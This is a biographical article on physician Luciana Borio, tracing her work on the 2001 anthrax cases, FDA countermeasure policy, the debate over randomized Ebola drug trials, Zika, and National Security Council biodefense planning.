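# Luciana Borio: a career in infectious disease medicine, drug regulation and biodefense

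## Medical training and early biodefense work, to 2008

Luciana Borio is a Brazilian-American physician who specializes in infectious disease and in preparing governments for epidemics and biological attacks. She has treated patients, reviewed medical products at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), served on the staff of the National Security Council and invested in biotechnology companies. As of November 2026, she is a venture partner at ARCH Venture Partners, which invests in young science companies. She is also an adjunct assistant professor of medicine at Johns Hopkins University and a senior fellow for global health at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research organization.

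Most of that work falls under biodefense, the measures a state takes to prepare for and respond to biological attacks and natural outbreaks, such as stockpiling antibiotics. Biosecurity means preventing the misuse of dangerous organisms, materials and knowledge, for example by locking a laboratory freezer. The stockpiled antibiotics are medical countermeasures, a term for drugs, vaccines, tests and devices meant for use in a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear emergency, or against an emerging disease. *Meet MCMi*, an FDA page about the agency's own countermeasures program, uses similar wording.

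Budget analysts sometimes count only defense against deliberate attacks as biodefense. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, put federal spending on civilian biodefense at $24.4 billion for fiscal years 2001 to 2005. Only about $6.4 billion of it went to programs solely for biodefense. The rest also served ordinary public health, hospitals or basic research.

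Borio said in *Unlocking Biotech's Potential*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, that she had wanted to be a doctor since about eighth grade. She is a native of Rio de Janeiro, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Luciana Borio* (2020). She earned her medical degree at George Washington University in 1996. She completed her residency in internal medicine at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell Medical Center in 1999, based on the dates in FDA's *Meet Luciana Borio, M.D., Assistant Commissioner for Counterterrorism Policy*. She then did a combined fellowship in infectious diseases at Johns Hopkins and in critical care medicine at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency.

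Both specialties care for the sickest patients. Infectious disease doctors treat infections themselves or advise other departments. *Assessment of the requisites of microbiology based infectious disease training* lists what colleagues expect of them: quick and accurate diagnosis, sensible antibiotic policy, monitoring of drug resistance, and infection control. Critical care doctors keep people alive while their organs fail, and the skills *Cardiac Critical Care* lists for their training include placing breathing tubes, running ventilators and replacing kidney function. In a severe outbreak, infectious disease doctors work out what the disease is, which drug might help and how to stop the infection spreading through the ward. Critical care doctors support patients until the drug can act, and that support is most of what the hospital can offer when no drug exists.

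### Two deaths from anthrax

Borio was still a fellow in October 2001, when inhalational anthrax, the form people get by breathing in the spores, appeared in the United States for the first time since 1976. On October 9, someone mailed a letter containing anthrax spores from New Jersey to Washington. It passed through a large postal facility before it was opened in a Senate office building on October 15. Over the next eleven days, five postal workers who had worked at the facility or handled its mail fell ill with inhalational anthrax.

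Two of the five died. *Death due to bioterrorism-related inhalational anthrax* (Borio, Frank and colleagues, 2001), with Borio as first author, reconstructed what had happened to them. The Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) put the paper online more than two weeks before the printed issue because of its public health importance, according to the NIH Clinical Center's *Anthrax Findings Presented By NIH Researcher* (2001).

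Neither man's early symptoms suggested a biological attack. The first man, aged 47, had nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain. The second, aged 55, had fever, weakness and aching muscles, and a doctor diagnosed a viral illness. Borio said both had felt sick enough to seek help, but neither had symptoms that would normally call for hospital admission or more tests. Doctors sent both home. They later developed chest pressure, trouble breathing and respiratory failure that required a ventilator. The first man died seven days after his symptoms began and the second after five, each within 24 hours of entering the hospital and despite antibiotics.

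News coverage of two other sick workers from the same postal facility finally prompted the men's doctors to make a working diagnosis of anthrax, Borio and colleagues wrote. Both men had raised white cell counts and unusually concentrated blood, and Borio told the NIH Clinical Center that flu patients normally have neither. Blood cultures quickly grew the long chains of bacteria typical of anthrax. The chest X-rays suggested pneumonia, and a doctor who relied on them alone could easily have ruled anthrax out.

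The other lesson was for health authorities, who needed to tell doctors promptly what was circulating, and for potential funders of rapid tests. The paper makes a stronger case for prompt communication than for any particular blood test, because outside information changed the diagnosis in both cases. Two fatal cases, with no comparison group of flu patients, can't show how reliably a white cell count distinguishes anthrax from other illnesses seen in an emergency room. They also can't show that an earlier diagnosis would have saved either man, though it would have led to earlier antibiotics.

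### Money, and an argument about laboratories

The letters killed five people, and the federal government began to prepare for a much larger attack. Federal biodefense funding, including military spending, rose from $1.3 billion in fiscal 2001 to $5.0 billion in 2002 and $7.2 billion in 2004, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). Biodefense funding for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent of the FDA and the NIH, grew from $324 million to nearly $3 billion in a single year. Funding had been rising before the attacks, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, but much more slowly. Congress passed a bioterrorism law in 2002 and the Project BioShield Act in 2004, which set up a $5.6 billion fund to buy countermeasures over ten years.

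Some scientists thought the biodefense money was making the country less safe. The FBI eventually alleged that Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefense scientist, had sent the anthrax letters. He killed himself as agents prepared to arrest him. In Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*, the Rutgers microbiologist Richard Ebright estimated that the number of people and institutions with access to live, virulent bioweapons agents had grown 20- to 30-fold, to some 15,000 people at 400 institutions. He regarded each as a possible source of the next attack. Michael Kurilla of the NIH answered that the country was "much better off", and pointed to new anthrax and smallpox vaccines close to delivery.

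Biodefense and biosecurity conflict here. Ebright's figures measure access, not incidents, so they don't show how much the danger grew. Still, if the FBI was right about Ivins, the attack that started the boom came from inside the kind of laboratory that became more common as a result.

### Advice on hemorrhagic fevers

Early in this expansion, in May 2002, Borio's second JAMA paper, *Hemorrhagic fever viruses as biological weapons* (Borio, Inglesby and colleagues, 2002), set out how doctors and health departments should respond if someone used Ebola or a related threat against civilians. Borio told Scientific American that nobody could predict such an attack, but "we in medicine and public health are obliged to prepare" (*Scientists Assess Potential Ramifications of Biological Attack with Hemorrhagic Fever Viruses*).

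The paper was a consensus statement by the 26 members of the Working Group on Civilian Biodefense, who came from academic hospitals, public health, the military, government agencies and emergency management. They searched MEDLINE, an index of medical journals, for work published from January 1966 to January 2002, and added older material and sources that members suggested. The group then commented on three formal drafts, and every member approved the last one. Doctors use this method when they need guidance but trials are missing. Pooling judgment can catch one expert's blind spot, but unanimous approval doesn't strengthen the underlying evidence.

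Much of the advice was traditional infection control, because few other measures were available. The group recommended that hospitals use strict barrier precautions, and airborne precautions as well, because it could not rule out airborne spread, though this seemed rare. It advised people who had been exposed to the virus but felt well to take no drugs and check their temperature twice a day. If it reached 101°F, they should start the antiviral ribavirin, unless doctors had ruled out a hemorrhagic fever or knew that the drug did not work against the virus involved.

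CIDRAP News' *Healthcare system not ready for attack with hemorrhagic fever viruses* (2002) also reports the group's longer list of recommendations. Rapid tests were a high priority because ordinary hospital and public health laboratories could not diagnose these diseases quickly and would have to send samples to one of two federal institutions. Only yellow fever had a licensed vaccine, and stocks were short. The group wanted ribavirin in the national stockpile, along with studies of whether it was safe and effective for these diseases. Stockpiling a drug before knowing whether it works is defensible for a rare disease that could arrive without warning, as long as someone runs the studies.

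### Pittsburgh, and the arithmetic of a stockpile

From 2003 to 2008 Borio was a senior associate at the Center for Biosecurity of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and an assistant professor of medicine at the university. The center's founder and director was Tara O'Toole, a physician who had run the biodefense center at Johns Hopkins and coauthored both JAMA papers. O'Toole later joined In-Q-Tel, an investment firm serving US intelligence agencies. The center's staff did not support bigger budgets uncritically. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, another coauthor of the 2002 paper who moved to Pittsburgh, told Scientific American that the NIH had never assessed exactly how much new top-containment laboratory space it needed.

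O'Toole was best known for Dark Winter (2001) and Atlantic Storm (2005), exercises that simulated covert smallpox outbreaks. Many experts praised them for exposing gaps such as a shortage of vaccine. Critics said they exaggerated the threat, and the dispute was largely over how many people each early case goes on to infect. O'Toole used ten and said that the available data supported it. At that rate, one infection leads to 1,000 new ones in the third round of spread, compared with 27 if each case infects three people.

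From 2001 to 2008, Borio also advised HHS on biodefense programs while holding other posts. According to the FDA, she implemented and managed mathematical modeling projects that estimated how bioterrorism would affect civilians' health, and so informed decisions on which countermeasures to buy.

By 2007, HHS had a written plan for deciding which medical countermeasures to buy against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The plan has four steps (HHS, 2007). The Department of Homeland Security first decides which agents pose a serious threat and estimates how many people a plausible, severe attack would expose. HHS then models how many of them would fall ill or die, including what happens when medicines arrive on a realistic timetable. Officials use those projections, and what the country already has, to work out the kinds and amounts of countermeasure required. The last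 step is deciding which requirements to fund first.

In its simplest form the third step is a short sum:

purchase = (people who need the product × doses per person) − usable stock

The first term is the difficult one. Suppose an attack exposes 100,000 people in a city to a bacterium, and nobody can tell them apart from 400,000 of their neighbors. Preventive antibiotics then have to cover all 500,000. If the model also projects that 10,000 will fall sick before the pills reach them, hospitals will need 10,000 courses of treatment, which may be a different and far more expensive drug. If delivery takes two days longer, the number of sick might double while the number needing prevention stays the same. The right purchase therefore depends on how quickly drugs can be delivered and dispensed, as well as on the microbe. According to *Requirements Setting*, from BARDA, the HHS office that funds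 the later development of countermeasures, officials also specify dosage form, shelf life, storage conditions, and who should get a scarce product first.

Even a good estimate didn't settle the order of priority, because the requirements for fourteen threats far exceeded the money. HHS considered spending everything on the worst threat or splitting the money equally among all fourteen, but chose to fund whatever would most improve overall preparedness. That approach requires judgment as well as modeling. By 2007 the stockpile held enough smallpox vaccine for every American and millions of doses of preventive antibiotics, but only thousands of doses for treating people already sick with anthrax, plague or tularemia.

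HHS was debating how far to trust the models. McKenzie (2004), in *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools*, drew on a series of meetings where the department brought modelers together with smallpox specialists and policy experts. McKenzie wanted continuing "creative tension" between modelers and policy experts, because modelers working alone may pursue questions that interest them but don't help anyone make decisions, while policy experts working alone may select information that suits their opinions. Someone with Borio's background could be useful in these discussions, since a doctor who has seen anthrax patients go undiagnosed knows that a model shouldn't assume treatment begins with the first fever.

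### D.A. Henderson

Borio's mentor in these years, by her account, was D.A. Henderson, the epidemiologist who led the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox. When he started, there were an estimated 10 to 15 million cases worldwide, and the disease was endemic in 33 countries, according to the University of Rochester. Pitt Chronicle's *Defeating Smallpox* reports that the campaign drew on as many as 150,000 workers and that in 1979 smallpox became the first human infectious disease officially declared eradicated.

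Henderson later turned to bioterrorism, and Borio worked at the same institutions as he did early in her career. Henderson headed the Johns Hopkins biodefense center and then, as Tuma reported in Discover, the new federal Office of Public Health Preparedness. He also coauthored the 2002 hemorrhagic fever paper and was afterwards a distinguished scholar at the center in Pittsburgh.

In March 2025, nine years after Henderson's death, the host of The Interconnect's *Unlocking Biotech's Potential* asked Borio which figure from the history of biology or medicine she would like to have dinner with. She chose Henderson, for his courage and "great imagination". Asked what made him courageous, she talked less about smallpox than about Washington, where he had dealt with many presidential administrations and "never compromised his positions, his integrity". William Foege, a former head of the Centers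 for Disease Control and Prevention who knew Henderson for more than fifty years, likewise described him to PBS as a man of strong convictions. In 2008, Borio left Pittsburgh to become a medical officer at the FDA.

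## The Food and Drug Administration, 2008–2017

Borio began at the FDA as a medical reviewer in the office that evaluates vaccines. By March 2011 she was a senior adviser in the Office of the Chief Scientist and acting director of the Office of Counterterrorism and Emerging Threats, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Advancing Regulatory Science for Medical Countermeasure Development* (2011). The counterterrorism office coordinates the agency's work on medical countermeasures and represents it in government planning for attacks and new diseases.

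Documents from the time show that Borio became assistant commissioner for counterterrorism policy between March 29, 2011, when an Institute of Medicine agenda gave only her acting title, and September 2012, when an FDA page gave the new one. Biographies give other dates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Luciana L. Borio* dates the post from 2010, which may be when she began work as acting director. Carnegie Corporation of New York lists it among the posts she held from 2015 to 2017.

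In March 2015 the FDA named Borio acting chief scientist because Stephen Ostroff was leaving that job to become acting commissioner. Her deputy, Carmen Maher, took over running the counterterrorism office day to day, according to BioCentury's *FDA appoints Borio acting chief scientist* (2015). Borio kept her existing titles and was still acting chief scientist two years later.

### Two ways around the usual evidence

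The FDA normally approves a drug after controlled trials in patients show that it works. In an emergency there may be no time for such trials, and for some threats they would be unethical. Borio's office relied on separate legal tools for these two problems.

An emergency use authorization permits the use of an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, while an emergency lasts. Under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it takes three decisions:

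1. A cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The health secretary does this for public health, the defense secretary for threats to the military and the homeland security secretary for domestic attacks.
2. The health secretary declares that the situation justifies emergency authorizations, usually for a type of product, such as tests for one virus.
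3. The FDA judges each product. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and it must be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective. Its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The "may be effective" standard is much lower than the standard for ordinary approval. The authorization ends when the health secretary ends the declaration, or earlier if the FDA revokes it. Declarations used to lapse after a year unless the secretary renewed them. A 2013 law removed that limit and let the secretary act on potential as well as actual public health emergencies.

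The FDA used the new flexibility in 2014 to authorize an Ebola test from the Defense Department. Borio told a House subcommittee in *Examining the U.S. Public Health Response to the Ebola Outbreak* (2014) that 14 laboratories in the United States had received the test. One of them used it to detect the virus in a traveler from Liberia, the first person diagnosed with Ebola in the country. In *Medical and Public Health Preparedness and Response* (2015), Borio told a Senate committee that the FDA also works with manufacturers and other agencies before a crisis to prepare files of safety and efficacy data on stockpiled products, so that it can make decisions quickly.

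Under the Animal Rule, adopted in 2002, the FDA can grant a product full approval based on evidence of effectiveness in animals when human efficacy trials would be unethical or unfeasible. Pneumonic plague is one example, because researchers can't infect volunteers with it and it rarely occurs naturally in the United States. The rule has four conditions. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the product prevents it. The product must work in more than one species, unless one species is a well-established model for the human response. The benefit in animals must correspond to the one doctors want in people, usually survival. The company must have enough data on how the product behaves in the body to choose an effective human dose. It must still test the product's safety in people.

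Plague antibiotics went through this process. In an agency blog post, *FDA's Medical Countermeasures initiative*, Borio reported that an advisory committee had voted unanimously on the significance of animal studies of fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics, for treating pneumonic plague. The FDA approved one of them, levofloxacin, for plague in 2012, and by February 2015 it had approved two antibiotics for treating or preventing the disease.

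The rule's weakness is its reliance on animals to predict what happens in people, which the toxicologist Lauren Black described at the 2011 workshop as a challenge for developers. The rule also cannot replace human trials when researchers are able to run them, as they were once Ebola had infected thousands of people.

### Influenza and a new initiative

Borio was still in the FDA's vaccine and biologics center when H1N1 influenza began to spread in 2009. PDA's *Luciana Borio, MD Food and Drug Administration*, a biography from her later FDA years, credits her as "instrumental in coordinating" the agency's response, and Carnegie gives her similar credit. Neither lists a decision she made, so it's hard to judge how much of the response she was responsible for. Her center's job was to license the pandemic vaccines, as FDA's *Addressing Pandemic Influenza Preparedness* describes.

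In October 2009, during the H1N1 pandemic, the FDA authorized emergency use of peramivir, an unapproved intravenous antiviral, for hospital patients with the virus. Five years later the agency approved the drug, but only for acute, uncomplicated influenza in adults. Emergency use had not shown whether peramivir helped the much sicker people who first received it, a problem that came up again in the later argument over Ebola drugs.

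In March 2010 a federal advisory board concluded that the FDA had been unable to fulfill its national security mission, largely for lack of resources. That August the agency launched the Medical Countermeasures Initiative, which Borio later led. According to the Center for Health Security (2022), the initiative was based partly on reviews of the response to the H1N1 pandemic. The FDA's *Medical Countermeasures Initiative Strategic Plan 2012-2016* aimed to improve the review of the most important products, develop better scientific methods for evaluating them, and update laws and policies for emergencies.

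Borio told the Senate committee in 2015 that the extra money had let the FDA hire experts and resolve problems that were holding products up. Her examples included a botulism antitoxin, a portable ventilator and a treatment for inhalational anthrax. The FDA approved the anthrax treatment for children as well as adults, although ethical concerns had kept its developers from studying it in children. Drug development takes many years, so the initiative can't have been solely responsible for any of these products, but more contact between reviewers and developers could plausibly have sped up some of them.

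### Ebola reaches Congress

Borio testified regularly before Congress about the West African Ebola epidemic. When she appeared before a House subcommittee on September 17, 2014, more than 4,500 confirmed and suspected cases and over 2,500 deaths had been reported. By mid-October, nearly 4,500 people had died. She said that more than 200 FDA employees were working on the response and that no drug or vaccine had yet proved safe and effective.

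She repeatedly told lawmakers that the main way to stop the epidemic was ordinary public health work: isolating patients, tracing their contacts and protecting health workers. The FDA mostly helped by speeding up other people's projects. It reviewed applications to test two vaccines in people, taking less than a week for each. It had authorized one Ebola test by her October appearance, six by November and seven by the following February. It also sent warning letters to companies selling fake Ebola cures.

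Drugs were the hardest part because manufacturers had made only small amounts of the experimental ones. In September, Borio said patients should get them through clinical trials where possible, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. Until trials existed, the FDA would keep allowing compassionate use, or treatment outside a trial when a doctor requests it and the expected benefit to the patient outweighs the risk. She was more emphatic in her November testimony, *Examining Medical Product Development in the Wake of the Ebola Epidemic* (2014), where she said properly designed trials were "the only way" to learn whether a drug worked, did little or caused harm.

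### The argument over control groups

By that autumn, few people still objected to giving Ebola patients unproven drugs. The debate was about whether a study should leave some patients without them.

Cox, Borio and Temple, who all worked at the FDA, argued for randomized controlled trials of Ebola drugs in *Evaluating Ebola Therapies* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2014). These trials would assign patients by chance to receive either the experimental drug plus the best available supportive care, such as fluids, or supportive care alone. The rival plan was to give the drug to as many patients as supplies allowed and compare their death rate with the rate in earlier outbreaks.

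Their main objection was that nobody knew what death rate to expect. Past outbreaks had killed from under 50% to over 80% of patients, and even modest supportive care probably improved survival. If an earlier outbreak killed 70% of patients, and a new clinic with better nursing lost only 50% while giving everyone a useless drug, a historical comparison would suggest that the drug saved 20 of every 100 patients. In a randomized trial, both groups would get the better nursing and about 50% of each would die, so the drug would show no benefit. A historical comparison can also hide a real but modest benefit if the new patients are sicker than the earlier ones.

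Safety was also a concern because developers were skipping much of the usual early testing, and some of the drugs had shown possible toxic effects. Ebola itself causes organ failure and bleeding, so without a control group doctors might not be able to tell a drug's toxic effects from those of the disease.

Cox and colleagues also answered the charge of cruelty. There were far more patients than doses, so most people would go without a drug whatever the study design. Most of the few doses given until then had gone to patients in the United States and Europe. They argued that it would be fairer to draw lots and to include trial sites in West Africa.

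They also did not accept that trials had to be slow. Researchers could check results as they came in and stop early if a drug clearly worked. They could also test several drugs against one shared control group, and any drug that succeeded would become part of standard care for everyone in the trial. The NIH had already drafted a protocol like this with the FDA and other agencies.

The bioethicist Clement Adebamowo and colleagues had made the opposing case in a letter to The Lancet in October. They complained that supporters of randomized trials treated them as "the only approach that should be considered" (quoted in Root, 2014). They agreed that such trials produce evidence and are useful in some situations, but with up to 70% of patients dying, they thought it unethical to assign anyone to a group that could not get the drug.

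The strongest argument for this view is a doctor's duty to the individual patient. Randomizing is usually acceptable when specialists don't know which group will do better, a condition that ethicists call equipoise. If most patients die under standard care, a drug that has saved infected animals can seem like the better choice even with serious side effects. A doctor who would want it for a family member can't sincerely tell a patient that the groups are equal. Treatment centers also needed the trust of frightened communities, and offering a possible treatment might bring people in, while visibly withholding it might keep them away. Finally, if a drug saved nearly everyone, a control group would hardly be needed to show that it worked.

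The scarcity argument answers part of this objection well. If a clinic has 50 doses and 500 patients, a lottery doesn't reduce the number of people treated, and it is fairer than favoring the well connected. But the argument no longer applies once there are enough doses for everyone. Cox and colleagues wrote that even then a randomized trial would give the definitive answer, and generally sooner. That would mostly benefit future patients, though, and the objection was about present ones.

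The possibility of harm is a better reply, because patients in the control group aren't clearly worse off if the drug might be toxic. So the disagreement was partly a factual one about how far to trust the animal results and how many patients would survive with good care alone. Of 27 patients treated in the United States or Europe, 22 survived, but many had received both experimental drugs and intensive care, so this figure couldn't show which had helped.

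### Two trials

The NIH-led trial tested ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies, in Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and the United States. According to the National Academies' *Integrating Clinical Research into Epidemic Response* (2017), it enrolled patients from March to November 2015, when the epidemic was already waning. Only 72 people took part, about 0.25% of all patients in the epidemic.

The investigators had decided before the trial to declare ZMapp effective only if the data showed at least a 97.5% probability that it was better than supportive care alone. The result, published in 2016, was 91.2%, according to the review *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease*. Fewer patients died with ZMapp, but its plausible effect ranged from a 36-percentage-point reduction in the death rate to a 7-point increase.

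The trial was too small. By the usual formula, researchers need about 145 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 37% to 22%, the rates in this trial, but it had only a quarter of that number in each group.

The next large test came in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where doctors first gave four experimental drugs outside a trial, under an emergency protocol. Within four months of the outbreak's declaration, they were randomizing patients among the same four drugs, according to *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease*. ZMapp served as the comparison, so every patient received an experimental drug. The trial started in November 2018 and had enrolled 681 people by August 2019, when its safety board recommended stopping the two weaker treatments. The 28-day death rates below for the Congo trial come from *Insights on Current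 FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection*.

| Trial | Treatment, with supportive care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa and US, 2015 | ZMapp | 8 of 36 (22%) |
| West Africa and US, 2015 | No experimental drug | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Congo, 2018–2019 | ZMapp | 50% |
| Congo, 2018–2019 | Remdesivir, an antiviral | 53% |
| Congo, 2018–2019 | mAb114, a single antibody | 35% |
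| Congo, 2018–2019 | REGN-EB3, three antibodies | 34% |

The FDA approved mAb114 and REGN-EB3 in late 2020.

On the factual question, these results strongly support Cox, Borio and Temple. ZMapp patients died at a rate of 22% in one trial and 50% in the other. If researchers had given mAb114 to every patient in Congo and compared the outcome with the 2015 trial, they would have found that 35% died, against 37% with no drug, and might well have abandoned a treatment that works. They could just as easily have overestimated ZMapp by comparing its 22% death rate in 2015 with the 70% from the Lancet debate, because the death rate among patients in that trial who never received ZMapp was also 33 points below 70%.

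Researchers used the rival design in Guinea during the West African epidemic. They gave patients the antiviral favipiravir without randomization and compared the results with those of earlier patients. Many specialists found the outcome hard to interpret, according to *Discovering Drugs for the Treatment of Ebola Virus*, and the evidence on the drug remains inconclusive.

The evidence is mixed on the claim that randomized trials would be quicker. The Congo trial identified two effective drugs in about nine months. The ZMapp trial was well designed, but it started late and enrolled too few patients to give a conclusive result.

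The ethical question is harder to settle with death rates. The Congo trial gave every patient an experimental drug, which avoided the worst of the ethical conflict but is possible only when there are several candidates. Even so, about half the patients received ZMapp or remdesivir, and at the trial's death rates, some 50 to 60 more of them died than would have with the better antibodies. Nobody could have known this when the trial began, and without the trial doctors might have gone on using the weaker drugs. That is a strong reason to randomize when experts are truly uncertain. But it doesn't settle whether a doctor with one promising drug, and enough of it for the whole ward, is right to withhold it from half the patients.

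### Zika

Borio applied the argument from the Ebola epidemic to the next emergency, Zika. The mosquito-borne virus had spread through Brazil in 2015, and officials there estimated between 500,000 and 1.5 million cases. Doctors suspected that infection during pregnancy caused microcephaly, in which a baby is born with an abnormally small head.

*Examining the U.S. Public Health Response to the Zika Virus*, Borio's March 2016 testimony to a House subcommittee, began with the blood supply. No test could yet screen donated blood for Zika, so the FDA advised places where the virus was spreading to bring in blood from elsewhere in the country, and asked people who might have been exposed to wait four weeks before donating. The agency had also authorized emergency use of an antibody test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Pregnant women needed an antibody test because the virus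 itself might be gone by the time they learned they had been exposed.

The agency was also reviewing a plan by the company Oxitec to release genetically engineered male mosquitoes at Key Haven, Florida. Their offspring die before adulthood, so the local mosquito population should shrink. Borio told the subcommittee that no field trial could go ahead until the FDA had published a draft environmental assessment, considered public comments on it and completed its own review.

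No Zika vaccines or treatments were in advanced development, but Borio expected people to demand them as soon as they existed, as they had with Ebola. She said regulators could accept more risk and uncertainty than usual to get products into human trials quickly, provided the trials were good enough to show whether the products worked.

She testified on Zika again in May 2017, still as acting chief scientist. Later that year the FDA lent her to the National Security Council, and Denise Hinton replaced her as acting chief scientist, according to Pink Sheet's *Chief Scientist At US FDA Is Hinton*.

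## The White House, In-Q-Tel and the arrival of COVID-19, 2017–2021

Borio became director for medical and biodefense preparedness at the National Security Council (NSC), a committee of senior officials, chaired by the president, that deals with foreign policy and defense. The council has its own staff in the White House. Tim Morrison, who supervised the NSC's biodefense work for a year from 2018, wrote in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office* (2020) that the staff's job is to make sure the president has every option needed for a decision, and that agencies then carry it out.

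A director on this staff oversees one policy area and ranks below a senior director. Directors can call agencies together, draft strategies and presidential orders, and follow up on late work. They can't spend an agency's budget, give orders to its employees or approve a drug.

Just Security's *Lessons Ignored* gives an example of why the government needs such people. During the 2014 Ebola scare, the White House wanted every traveler from the affected countries to arrive through one of five airports and then report to a local health department for 21 days. The plan required the aviation regulator, border officers, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal health department and the states, and none of them could have arranged it alone.

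Borio worked in the directorate for global health security and biodefense, which the Obama administration had set up after the West African Ebola epidemic. Timothy Ziemer, a retired rear admiral who had run the President's Malaria Initiative, led the directorate from 2017. He reported to both the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser, according to Government Executive's *Ebola Returns Just as the White House Loses Its Top Biodefense Expert*.

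Earlier presidents had differed on whether biodefense needed its own staff. Bill Clinton's NSC had a dedicated biodefense official. George W. Bush's administration cut the position, then gradually built a team after the anthrax letters. Barack Obama at first split the work between two other teams.

### May 2018

On May 7, 2018, Borio spoke at Emory University in Atlanta, where the university and the CDC were holding a one-day meeting for the centenary of the 1918 influenza pandemic (CDC, *1918 Pandemic Flu Symposium*, 2018). She called pandemic flu the country's top health security concern. "Are we ready to respond? I fear the answer is no," she said, according to the Press Herald.

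Her reasons were mostly about vaccines. Axios' *Pandemic flu is #1 health security concern* (2018) reported that manufacturers made 85% of seasonal flu vaccine in chicken eggs, a six-month process she described as 1950s technology. She also complained that China was not sharing virus samples as it had agreed to through the World Health Organization, which made it harder to design a good vaccine. The country also could not keep a pandemic out. "We do not close borders to control flu," she said in a quote published in KFF's *Trump Administration Views Influenza As Priority Health Security Issue*.

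Ziemer left the NSC the next day, as Williams also reports in *Head of Global Health Security Ousted from White House*. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak that same day. That week the administration asked Congress to cancel $252 million left over from the West African epidemic.

Nobody replaced Ziemer, and his directorate stopped existing as a separate unit. The Press Herald reported that two of his staff moved to the unit for weapons of mass destruction and that another official's position moved to the unit for international organizations. An NSC spokesman said Ziemer had left "on the warmest terms", but someone familiar with the reorganization told the newspaper that he had been pushed out.

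There is no sign that Borio meant her speech as a protest, though its timing made it look like one. The new national security adviser, John Bolton, had already announced plans to streamline the NSC, and her complaints about eggs and virus samples had nothing to do with its structure. She stayed on under Andrea Hall, the senior director for weapons of mass destruction and biodefense.

### Which Ebola outbreak?

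The Council on Foreign Relations writes that Borio coordinated the response to "the Ebola epidemic in West Africa" while at the NSC from 2017 to 2019. NTI, a nonprofit on whose board she sits, uses the same words in *Luciana Borio, M.D*. But that epidemic ran from 2014 to 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (2019), and Borio worked on it at the FDA.

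Her NSC work was on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. She and Hall signed the White House article *Trump Administration Supports Response to Ebola Outbreak in Congo*, which names them as the officials overseeing the American response for the NSC. It was published after May 22, 2018, which shows that she still had a leading part in epidemic work after Ziemer left.

It also gives a good idea of who did what. The NSC staff regularly brought the agencies together to share information and set priorities. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) contributed up to $8 million, including $5 million the secretary of state had released from an emergency fund. The CDC sent Ebola specialists, and BARDA shipped rapid tests. As an official account, it presents the response as a success, but there's little reason to doubt its list of who was in charge.

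That outbreak ended in July. A far larger one began in another part of the country in August 2018 and had caused 1,954 confirmed and probable cases and 1,312 deaths by May 30, 2019. Ziemer, who by then worked at USAID, gave those figures in his testimony, *Written Statement of Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer* (2019). Morrison credits the NSC's biodefense staff with coordinating the American response to the second outbreak. Borio was on that staff for about the first seven months of the outbreak, though no account separates her part from her colleagues'. "West Africa" in the two biographies is most likely a mistake for "Congo" that one copied from the other or both took from the same text.

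### Influenza vaccines and drug resistance

On September 19, 2019, about six months after Borio left the NSC, Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13887*, which addressed the problem she had described at Emory. The Council on Foreign Relations credits her with coordinating the order's development, and Carnegie Corporation of New York credits her with helping to initiate the national vaccine strategy that followed in 2020. Morrison attributes the order to the biodefense team as a whole. The order describes the problem much as her speech did, but she was not at the NSC for the last months of drafting.

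According to the order, making flu vaccine in eggs causes several problems. It takes months, and an outbreak of disease in poultry could cut off the egg supply. Manufacturers also have to use viruses adapted to growing in eggs, which can introduce mutations that make the vaccine less effective. The alternatives are to grow the virus in cell cultures or to make one of its proteins by genetic engineering, which requires no flu virus. Both are faster but cost more. FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said at the time that early data from the 2017–2018 season suggested cell-based vaccines had worked about 20% better than egg-based ones.

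Companies had little reason to switch to faster production, because a seasonal vaccine earns the same whether it takes two months to make or six, as long as it arrives before winter. Speed becomes valuable only in a pandemic, and a company can't count on one happening when it decides whether to pay for a new factory. The order therefore treated faster production as something the government would have to encourage.

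The executive order set up a task force under the secretaries of defense and health and gave it 120 days, until January 17, 2020, to deliver a five-year plan. The health department had to estimate the cost of expanding vaccine production by faster methods, making more adjuvants (ingredients that strengthen the immune response, so each dose needs less vaccine), and filling more vials. The CDC was to compare the newer vaccines with egg-based ones more quickly. The NIH had to provide timelines for vaccines that protect against many flu strains for years. The Pentagon had to estimate the cost of buying only vaccines made in the United States by faster methods, and Medicare's administrators had to review how the government pays for flu shots.

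Most of these are instructions to estimate, study or plan. Agencies had to estimate the cost of a problem they had known about for years, but they did not have to build anything. Schumaker (2019) pointed out in *President Trump issues executive order to improve flu vaccine* that the order came with no new money. An order like this is typical of what an NSC staff can achieve without Congress.

The Council on Foreign Relations' biography of Borio also says she coordinated efforts against antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them, but it gives no example of a decision or document. Infection Control Today's *U.S. Challenges World to Intensify Global Fight Against Antibiotic Resistance* reports that the FDA announced plans in September 2018 to encourage new antibiotics and more careful use of existing ones, and that a federally backed program called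 CARB-X was investing more than $500 million in new drugs, vaccines and tests. These were agency projects, and some began before she took the role, so one line in a biography is not enough to credit her with them.

### Dissolved or merged

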